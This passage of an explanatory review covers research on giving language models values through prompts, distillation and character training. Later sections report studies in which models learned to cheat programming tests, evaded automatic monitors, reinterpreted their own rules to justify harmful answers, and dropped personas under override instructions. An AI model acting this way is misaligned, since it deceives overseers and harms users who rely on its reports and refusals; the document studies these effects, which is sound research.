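|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.15 | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Conformity | 3.41 | 3.79 | 3.82 |
| Tradition | 2.47 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Security | 3.76 | 4.01 | 4.16 |
| Universalism | 4.04 | 4.17 | 4.41 |
| Self-direction | 3.61 | 3.88 | 4.13 |
| Hedonism | 1.26 | 1.87 | 2.51 |
| Stimulation | 1.85 | 2.35 | 2.99 |

Hedonism, stimulation and tradition gained the most from PICACO but still had the lowest scores. The low scores are partly reasonable, since a good answer about tax revenue would express little hedonism. In a separate test with two to eight helpful and harmless values, scores tended to fall as the number of values grew. This fits the idea of a bottleneck, though the added values may have been harder to express.

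We can infer little from these results about the woman offered a boat trip. The team thought it implausible for one response to embody all ten Schwartz values, so they never put tradition and stimulation in the same set. Their only test of directly opposed values was a case study of two pairs. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to combine self-direction with conformity while completing the sentence "When I am perseverant, I…". It praised both personal goals and disciplined persistence, without having to choose between the values. Jiang and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, an extension for real conflicts that separates what two values share from what divides them. They also acknowledge that their method may produce compromises. A reply that speaks warmly of both prayers and sailing could score well on both values without answering her question.

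A better test would use only requests for which the values support different advice. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes one way to build one. Language models write opposing pieces of advice, and other models check that the two sides conflict, are about equally defensible and are worded fairly.

The three target models are also old. When Jiang and colleagues tried o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, the plain instruction worked much better than with GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama, although PICACO still improved on it. The bottleneck may therefore be smaller in current models.

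Comparisons with other prompts can't show whether training would do better or worse than PICACO, but an appendix also compares it with versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on about 1,500 to 2,000 original examples. The best of these scored 3.78 on the Confucian set, almost matching PICACO's 3.79, but the same fine-tuning approach scored only 3.31 on the eight helpful and harmless values. These results are uneven and come from little data, so they are weak evidence about what a developer's full training could achieve.

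### Telling the model which value comes first

Another approach is to rank the values. Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, call such a ranking an ethical policy. In one of their dilemmas, Monica has done most of the work on a research paper. Her friend Aisha, who fell ill during the project, asks to be first author because it would help her get into a PhD programme. A policy that favours Aisha can take three forms:

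- Level 2 ranks general principles: loyalty over objective impartiality.
- Level 1 adds what they apply to: loyalty to a friend over professional impartiality.
- Level 0 names the particular case: loyalty to Aisha over the scientific norms of publishing.

For the boat trip, these might be "tradition over stimulation", "family ceremonies over travel" and "leading these prayers over this crossing". The last one almost states the answer, so following it takes little moral judgment.

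Rao and colleagues wrote 18 policies for each of four dilemmas, covering the three levels, three types of ethical theory, and each ranking along with its reverse. They gave five OpenAI models a dilemma and a policy, without examples, and asked whether the person should act, shouldn't, or whether the model couldn't decide. Averaged over the three types of theory, the models agreed with the researchers' own answers this often:

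| Model | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.5% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | 63.2% | 86.1% | 84.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 75.0% | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.2% | 72.9% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

GPT-3 seldom changed its verdict, whatever the policy. The other models did better when the ranking specified what the principles applied to, but naming the exact case didn't consistently improve them further. This result is encouraging for operators, who can write the first kind of ranking (a Level 1 policy) in advance but can't foresee every case.

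The answer key is debatable, since five human annotators matched it only 63% to 71% of the time. A high score therefore partly means that a model read the policies as the researchers did. Every policy was also supposed to settle its dilemma, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would notice when a ranking left the question open. An operator would want a model to notice this when a general policy is applied to an unusual case.

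A ranking of values can also fail when it conflicts with a model's existing tendencies. In another dilemma, Rajesh, who eats meat, can get a home near his work in an Indian village only by deceiving neighbours whose cultural beliefs he doesn't share. The policy ranked compassion for those beliefs above justice, but GPT-4 still answered that he should take the home, on the grounds that he could respect his neighbours and continue to eat meat.

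Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, provide further evidence from small open models. They stated a priority between two values in the system prompt, then reversed it while keeping the user's request the same. For three pairs of values, they tried to predict which replies would violate the stated priority. Predictions based only on which value had priority scored about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This implies that the models followed some rankings more readily than their opposites, at least as judged by a language model.

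A prompt can change how strongly recent large models express a value. Zhang and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, answer from the perspective of someone who favoured a value, someone who opposed it, and no one in particular. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the replies expressed the value most from the favourable perspective and least from the opposing one. However, a model might still choose another value over the favoured one when it has to choose between them.

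Rao and colleagues tested rankings of only two principles at a time, and eight values form 28 pairs. A single ranking of all eight would settle every pair, but too rigidly. Under "tradition over stimulation", the woman would have to give up the crossing even for a custom that nobody in her family still cares about. Rao and colleagues note that pluralists who follow the philosopher W. D. Ross deny that any strict hierarchy of principles can resolve every moral conflict. An operator can write exceptions into the policy, but each one is another instruction that the model may fail to follow.

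## How do prompted values compare with trained ones?

An operator could train a value into the model's weights instead of adding more and more exceptions to a prompt, so that the value no longer depends on text in the context window. One simple way is to train the model to behave without the prompt as it does with it. Askell and colleagues introduced this technique, called context distillation, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*.

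### Training a prompt into the weights

Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from putting that text in its prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 without any context, though it quickly picks up the sequence if someone starts counting. Similarly, fine-tuning on the whole text of the frank prompt would make the model predict more conversations about short stories and café leases, but the operator wants it to answer every request as if those four exchanges were in its prompt.

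Context distillation aims at exactly that:

1. The software puts the prompt C before a piece of text X, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns probabilities to each token of X.
2. The model in training receives X without the prompt and assigns its own probabilities.
3. Training adjusts that model's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the frozen copy's.

The quantity to minimise is

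L(θ) = D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)),

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training with weights θ, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The prompt stays the same throughout, while X varies over a large body of text, such as the original pre-training data.

Suppose a reply about a short story can open in only two ways, "Not yet" or "Lovely". With the frank prompt, the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and without it, 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at the start of training is

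0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 1.36.

When the unprompted model gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence has fallen to about 0.03. It reaches 0 when the model is as blunt without the prompt as it originally was with it.

The distilled model doesn't need the prompt in its context window, which saves space and computation. In principle, distillation could also work with a prompt too long for the window. Askell and colleagues distilled their 14 example conversations and found that the distilled model performed about as well as the prompted one on many of their tests, but not all. In larger models, distillation reduced toxic language about as much as the prompt did. People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which the team calls weak evidence that distillation makes the model slightly worse.

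*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) lists two drawbacks of context distillation. In theory, the distilled model can be no better than the original model with its prompt, and the training may make its output less varied. These drawbacks help the paper's case for its own rival method, but the first follows naturally from the objective, because the model learns to match the prompted behaviour, including its faults. If the four frank replies leave the prompted model blunt with a writer whose story has already gone to the judges, the distilled model will tend to be blunt with that writer too.

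### What a prompt adds inside the model

A prompted model and an unprompted one may differ in their internal activity even when they express the same value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in instruction-tuned models, mainly Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. (This is not the Han who studied retrieved examples.) The prompts were instructions to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values.

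The team sent each model 26,334 real user requests, once with an empty system prompt and once with an instruction about a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. For every reply, the team averaged the model's internal activity over all the tokens, which gives one long list of numbers. They then calculated a difference-in-means vector,

v = average over replies that express the value − average over replies that don't.

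Averaging over thousands of replies should cancel out their subject matter and leave mostly what distinguishes replies that express a given value, such as tradition. Each value gets two vectors, u from the unprompted replies and p from the prompted ones.

If u and p pointed in exactly the same direction, a prompt would only make the model do more of what it already does. In fact they overlapped partly. To isolate what u has that p lacks, the team subtracted the part of u that lies along p:

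u′ = u − (u·p / p·p) p.

For example, if p is (2, 0) and u is (1, 1), then u′ is (0, 1). Swapping u and p in the formula gives p′, the part of the prompted vector that the unprompted one lacks.

Activation steering means adding a multiple of a vector to a model's internal activity while it writes, which shows what the vector does. The table gives the average increase in how strongly Qwen2.5 7B expressed a value, across ten values and five languages.

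| Vector added | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted (u) | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted (p) | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed (u′) | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed (p′) | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted vectors steer slightly better. That advantage comes almost entirely from the questionnaire, where the model picks an answer from a fixed scale. When the model answered in its own words, the two vectors were nearly equal. The prompted vector may therefore be better at producing the right answer on a questionnaire than at changing what the model says in a conversation.

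The part that u and p share seems to contain most of the meaning. When the team plotted the shared direction for each of the ten values, related values fell close together, roughly as in Schwartz's circle. The parts that differed did not form this pattern.

The prompt adds something more general. Subtracting u from p for each of the ten values gives differences that point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. A direction shared by tradition, power and hedonism can hardly be specific to any one of them. Han and colleagues suspected that it reflects compliance with instructions, so they tested it on harmful requests accompanied by system prompts that encouraged the model to comply. Adding the average difference to the model's internal activity raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rate on one set of requests from 13.3% to 97.2%, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 27.0% to 89.0%.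 The same direction helped with an instruction to use particular grammatical genders in translation, but barely helped with strict formatting rules that the models seemed unable to follow anyway.

This suggests that a model expresses a prompted value partly because it is following instructions. If so, a later instruction should be able to compete with that value. The result doesn't mean that asking a model to value tradition makes it unsafe, because the team added the direction artificially.

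The unprompted vectors led to more varied replies, in which 65.4% of three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 61.9% for the prompted vectors. The gap widened to 71.3% against 34.3% when the overlap between the vectors was removed. When expressing achievement, the model often used "work" and "project" with the unprompted vector, and tended to use "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. The full vectors differ only a little, though, and they scored the same on one measure that corrects for length. Varied wording is also only modestly useful in moral advice, since someone who has written a weak cover letter would benefit more from a consistent verdict.

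The paper describes unprompted values as learned in training, but the team didn't train any model on a new value. They compared a finished model's default behaviour with its behaviour under instructions. A value newly added by fine-tuning may work differently inside the model, so the results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

### Character training

Developers who want to give a model lasting values often start with a constitution, a written statement of the values and character the model should have. Character training builds both into the model's weights. Large AI companies use it but have not published all the details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version and compared it with putting the same constitution in a system prompt.

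They wrote constitutions for 11 personas, each with about ten statements in the first person. Most of the personas are matters of manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or remorseful. Three concern values more directly: a "loving" assistant, a "misaligned" one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice, and a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first. The last is the closest to the assistant in the frank prompt. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on each persona as follows:

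1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of requests with the constitution in its system prompt. The model to be trained answers the same requests without it.
2. Preference training makes answers like the larger model's more likely and answers like the smaller model's own less likely.
3. The resulting model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a biography or a diary entry, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself.
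4. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts reinforces the persona and fills in details that the constitution left out.

The first two steps resemble context distillation, since the model learns to behave without a prompt as another model did with one. The training therefore partly relies on a prompt, and the rest of this section compares a constitution in the context window with the same constitution's effects on the weights.

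### Asking a model to drop its persona

To test how firmly the models kept their personas, Maiya and colleagues gave them 500 requests and added one of eight instructions to drop any role-play. One instruction was to "respond in a natural, genuine way that feels true to your real identity". Others were to use a neutral tone or the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from each reply. Models with the constitution in a system prompt lost their personas easily and often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering preserved the personas much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The fully trained models kept their personas best on average.

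The test somewhat favours training. A prompted model has to drop its persona to obey the instruction "Ignore any previous stylistic instructions", while a trained model can obey and stay in character because the persona is its normal way of responding. Still, this is a real advantage when the instruction comes from someone the operator doesn't want the model to obey. For example, a user hoping for praise could add that sentence to a request and get a model prompted to be frank to stop being frank, but the sentence might not work on a model trained to be frank.

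The result is harder to interpret for other instructions. If a user asks for a neutral tone and a poetic model keeps rhyming, the classifier detects the persona and this counts as a success. Most users would say that a joking or poetic assistant that did this had ignored their request. How firmly a model should keep a trait depends on the trait, and a single persistence score doesn't reflect that.

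In a second test, GLM 4.5 Air judged whether trained or prompted replies were more coherent, given the intended persona. The trained version won 89.2% of the comparisons for Llama, 93.4% for Qwen and 56.5% for Gemma. Gemma's figure has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is compatible with a tie. Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma exaggerated less than the other two models when prompted with a constitution, which could explain the difference. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the training answers, so its judgments may have been biased toward replies that resembled its own.

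Another experiment measured models' character from their behaviour, because models' descriptions of their own values are a poor guide to how they behave. The team named two traits in a system prompt, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. A judge then inferred the choice from the reply. Over 25,000 replies, this produced a ranking of about 150 traits for each model. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The constitution therefore gave the models similar characters, as a developer would want.

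The paper reports little loss of general ability except with the misaligned persona, but one of its results doesn't fit. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% after training on the flourishing constitution and to 47.4% after training on the loving one. A persona that promises hard truths shouldn't make a model repeat more falsehoods. Llama's score fell three points with the flourishing persona, while Gemma's hardly changed.

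Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend checks by human raters. All the prompts contained constitutions but no worked examples. Examples might make a persona more stable, because the model would have several in-character replies to continue from, or they might make no difference.

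The tests mostly measured the models' manner of speaking. The paper makes the same point about one of its examples, in which a user asks where to buy steroids and the sarcastic, casual and poetic models all decline, each in its own style. A frank model could likewise keep its blunt tone under pressure and still misjudge when bad news is worth giving.

### Do explanations teach more than rules or examples?

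Several papers from 2026 suggest that training on explanations of values works better than training on rules or demonstrations. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, citing *Model Spec Midtraining* by Chloe Li and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov and colleagues, and a paper by de la Fuente and Conmy.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) summarises two of these works in more detail. Chloe Li and colleagues compared training on bare rules with training that also explained the values behind them, and found that the explanations made a model less likely to reinterpret its rules to justify breaking them. Kutasov and colleagues found that good behaviour can carry over better to new situations when a model learns the values behind it as well as examples of it. The evidence in these summaries supports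 adding explanations to rules or examples, but it doesn't show that explanations alone would work better than a good set of examples.

Dhoot and colleagues compared a constitution with demonstrations more directly, using an unusual value. They wanted models to be cautious with money and other resources, because a cautious AI should be easier to pay for its cooperation and less tempted by a long shot at seizing power. For an amount of money x, the intended preferences follow

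u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where u is how much the model should value x dollars. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before. An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth the same as about $38 for certain, so the model should accept a sure $40 instead. It should still turn down a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600. A rule of always playing safe would get the second choice wrong.

The team wrote 12 constitutions describing this attitude and tested each in the system prompt of four models (Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B). They also distilled each constitution into the models' weights. For comparison, they trained the models on demonstrations, including 1,000 worked answers in the same multiple-choice format as the main test. The distillation training did not include that format.

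On the main test, all four models readily followed the constitution when it was in the prompt. After distillation, the Gemma models came close to their prompted versions, but the Qwen models improved much less. Gemma also needed more than about 2 million tokens of training before its behaviour changed much. So a value that a model easily adopts from a prompt may be hard to train into it, at least with this method.

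The results changed when the team altered the format, such as by replacing the numbers with words like "likely" or removing the menu of options. On the tests of caution, the best distilled versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time. These figures are the best of 12 attempts, so they somewhat overstate how well the constitutions worked. Models trained on demonstrations made the intended choice 46% to 57% of the time, and often answered in the template they had learned and bet the whole budget. With Gemma, the demonstrations did as well as the constitution or better. Overall, a constitution generalised better on two of the four models.

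Both distilled Qwen models also did better on these changed formats than they did with the constitution in the prompt. This is consistent with the idea that a distilled model can't surpass its prompted original, because that limit applies to how well the model matches the prompted behaviour on its training data. On other kinds of question, it may do better or worse than the original. The larger Gemma model, for example, became too cautious and turned down every good bet in a test of gambles close to the threshold.

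The wording of the constitution also mattered. Statements about what the model is, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures beginning "Whenever a decision…". Dhoot and colleagues take this to agree with the research on explanations, but "I am risk-averse" gives no reason for being risk-averse. The experiment therefore supports describing a character over listing procedures, but it is not evidence that giving reasons helps.

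Adding two or four worked gambles to the constitution usually made the trained models slightly worse, especially Gemma. Half the examples favoured the safe option and half the gamble, so that they wouldn't simply teach caution. One reason they didn't help may be that every constitution already contained the formula for u(x), which determines every choice between sums of money. Frankness has no such formula, so examples would have more to add there.

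### Three reasons for the same rules

Khursheed and colleagues tested the value of giving reasons by training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, on three constitutions. All three contained the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favour America. They included the last two because the original model lacks those preferences, which makes it easy to see whether training has worked. One constitution gave no reasons. In another, the stated reason for following the rules was that the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from the one about America, for instance on the grounds that the country's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

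The model was trained first on invented documents that described the rules, then on answers it had given with the constitution in its prompt, and finally with reinforcement learning, using another model as the judge. Afterwards it almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American companies. When asked why, it gave the reason in its own constitution.

But the reasons made little other difference. Models trained on the three constitutions behaved about equally well on tests of honesty and harmful conduct, and none consistently resisted later bad training better than the others. This counts against the idea that just any explanation will help. It is weaker evidence about whether good explanations help, because national interest is a strange reason not to hurt people and does little to help a model decide what counts as harm. The team also trained only one model on each constitution, so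 they could have missed a moderate benefit.

A more useful explanation to give the frank assistant might be that criticism helps while someone can still act on it and mostly hurts afterwards. None of these experiments tested a reason so closely tied to the behaviour it is meant to guide.

### Side effects on other values

Training a model on one value can change how it acts on others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. (This team is separate from the Liu and colleagues who studied similarity search.) They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time, once with preference training and once with supervised fine-tuning. They then tested each trained model on all 66 values, using thousands of scenarios in which two values conflict.

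Let a be how often the original model sides with some value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ how often it does after training on a different value. The effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

Suppose a model's responses favor kindness in 60% of conflicts. If training on frankness raises this rate to 70%, G is 0.25, because the rate has risen by a quarter of the 40 points between 60% and 100%. If the training lowers the rate to 45%, G is −0.25, because the rate has fallen by a quarter of its original value.

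A developer would like to know these effects before training. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted them, with a correlation of only 0.05. Comparing texts that showed each value in action worked considerably better. The best method used difference-in-means vectors, much like those of Han and colleagues, and compared the model's internal activity in responses that supported a value with its activity in responses that opposed it. This method reached a correlation of 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89 for methods of this kind.

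So even the best prediction leaves most of the variation unexplained, and developers have to test for side effects after training. For someone writing a constitution, the more useful finding is that descriptions of values failed to predict these side effects. Two values can look compatible when described and still change a model's behaviour in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Dhoot and colleagues found a smaller unexpected effect of this kind, in which all four of their models came to prefer quicker rewards.

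Prompts have side effects too. In Yehudai and colleagues' experiments, a prompt about one value shifted a model's questionnaire answers about the other nine. But if a prompt that asks for frankness makes an assistant dismissive, an operator can edit the prompt the same day, whereas a developer who had trained the model to be frank would have to train it again.

### How well do trained values last?

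Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it values, and the later training may work against those values. If the automatic tests in a coding exercise are easy to cheat, reinforcement learning will reward cheating, even if the constitution calls for honesty. Khursheed and colleagues set up two kinds of training that rewarded breaking the rules and tracked how long the values lasted.

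The first kind of training rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests at the start and 82% after 60 steps. Models with character training reached 60% after 60 steps and had caught up with the original after 120. Also rewarding them for following the constitution on other requests slowed the rise further, to 65% after 120 steps. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly as the other character-trained models, so the delay seems to come mostly from character training in general rather than from that rule.

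The rules still affected how the models reasoned. Before 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply. One described a homemade blade as "just a small weapon". The original model's reasoning included such an argument before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. Training had taught the models that they had rules to respect, and under pressure they reinterpreted those rules rather than dropping them. Someone monitoring the reasoning could at least look for signs of this.

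The second kind of training rewarded cheating on programming tasks. On one set of tasks that could be passed only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with character training also learned to cheat, even when a quarter of each training step still rewarded them for following the constitution in conversation. On another set of programming tasks, automatic monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's, apparently because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

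The models kept some of their trained character in behaviour that the new training did not reward. After learning to cheat at programming, the character-trained models gamed simple written tasks about half as often as the original model did. After learning to answer harmful maths problems, their rate of lying barely rose, while the original model's rose more. The preference for America often faded under both kinds of training, but the preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted.

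A prompt has the advantage that later training doesn't change it, but it only works if the model still acts on it. Khursheed and colleagues showed the constitution again to the models that had learned to answer harmful maths problems, and also tried starting their reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level. Later training can teach a model to get around a value in its prompt as well as one in its weights.

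The experiment was deliberately extreme. Half of the requests in the first kind of training contained the trigger, and every programming task in the second could be cheated. The team tested only one model at one size. Other work they review had mixed results, and in some of it values lasted through later training that didn't reward the opposite behaviour. Ordinary training probably erodes values more slowly, but it's unclear by how much.

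### When a prompt is the better choice

A prompt needs little data. Askell and colleagues found that prompting could beat fine-tuning when there were only a few examples of the desired behaviour. They suggest that a prompt selects among the model's existing patterns, while fine-tuning changes the model's predictions about text in general. Zhao and colleagues later saw a similar advantage for prompting in general assistance, at least with Llama 3.1 8B. In contrast, Maiya and colleagues' method used about 14 million tokens of training text for each persona and model to convey a constitution of around ten sentences.

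People can also read a prompt. If an assistant is too harsh, the operator can look through the four replies for the cause and add a gentler one. Someone else can check and dispute the change. The same value is much harder to inspect when it is spread over billions of weights, and the constitution used in training is an unreliable guide to what the model learned, as Gemma's excessive caution shows.

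Prompts are easy to change, so they work well for values on which people reasonably differ. A writing school that wants blunt feedback and a hospice that wants gentle conversation can use the same model with different prompts, and either can change its prompt later. Prompts work much less well for a rule against helping people make weapons, because the operator doesn't want that rule to depend on who wrote the latest instruction.

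Operators and developers can also use both prompting and training. A prompt is a quick way to try out a value, find where it fails, and revise the wording or examples. Once the behaviour has held up on difficult cases, a developer can distil it into the weights and keep a short prompt for the parts that should stay easy to change. Askell and colleagues found that adding a small prompt after training removed much of the difference between distilling a long prompt and fine-tuning on it, so the choice of training method may matter less when some prompt remains in place.
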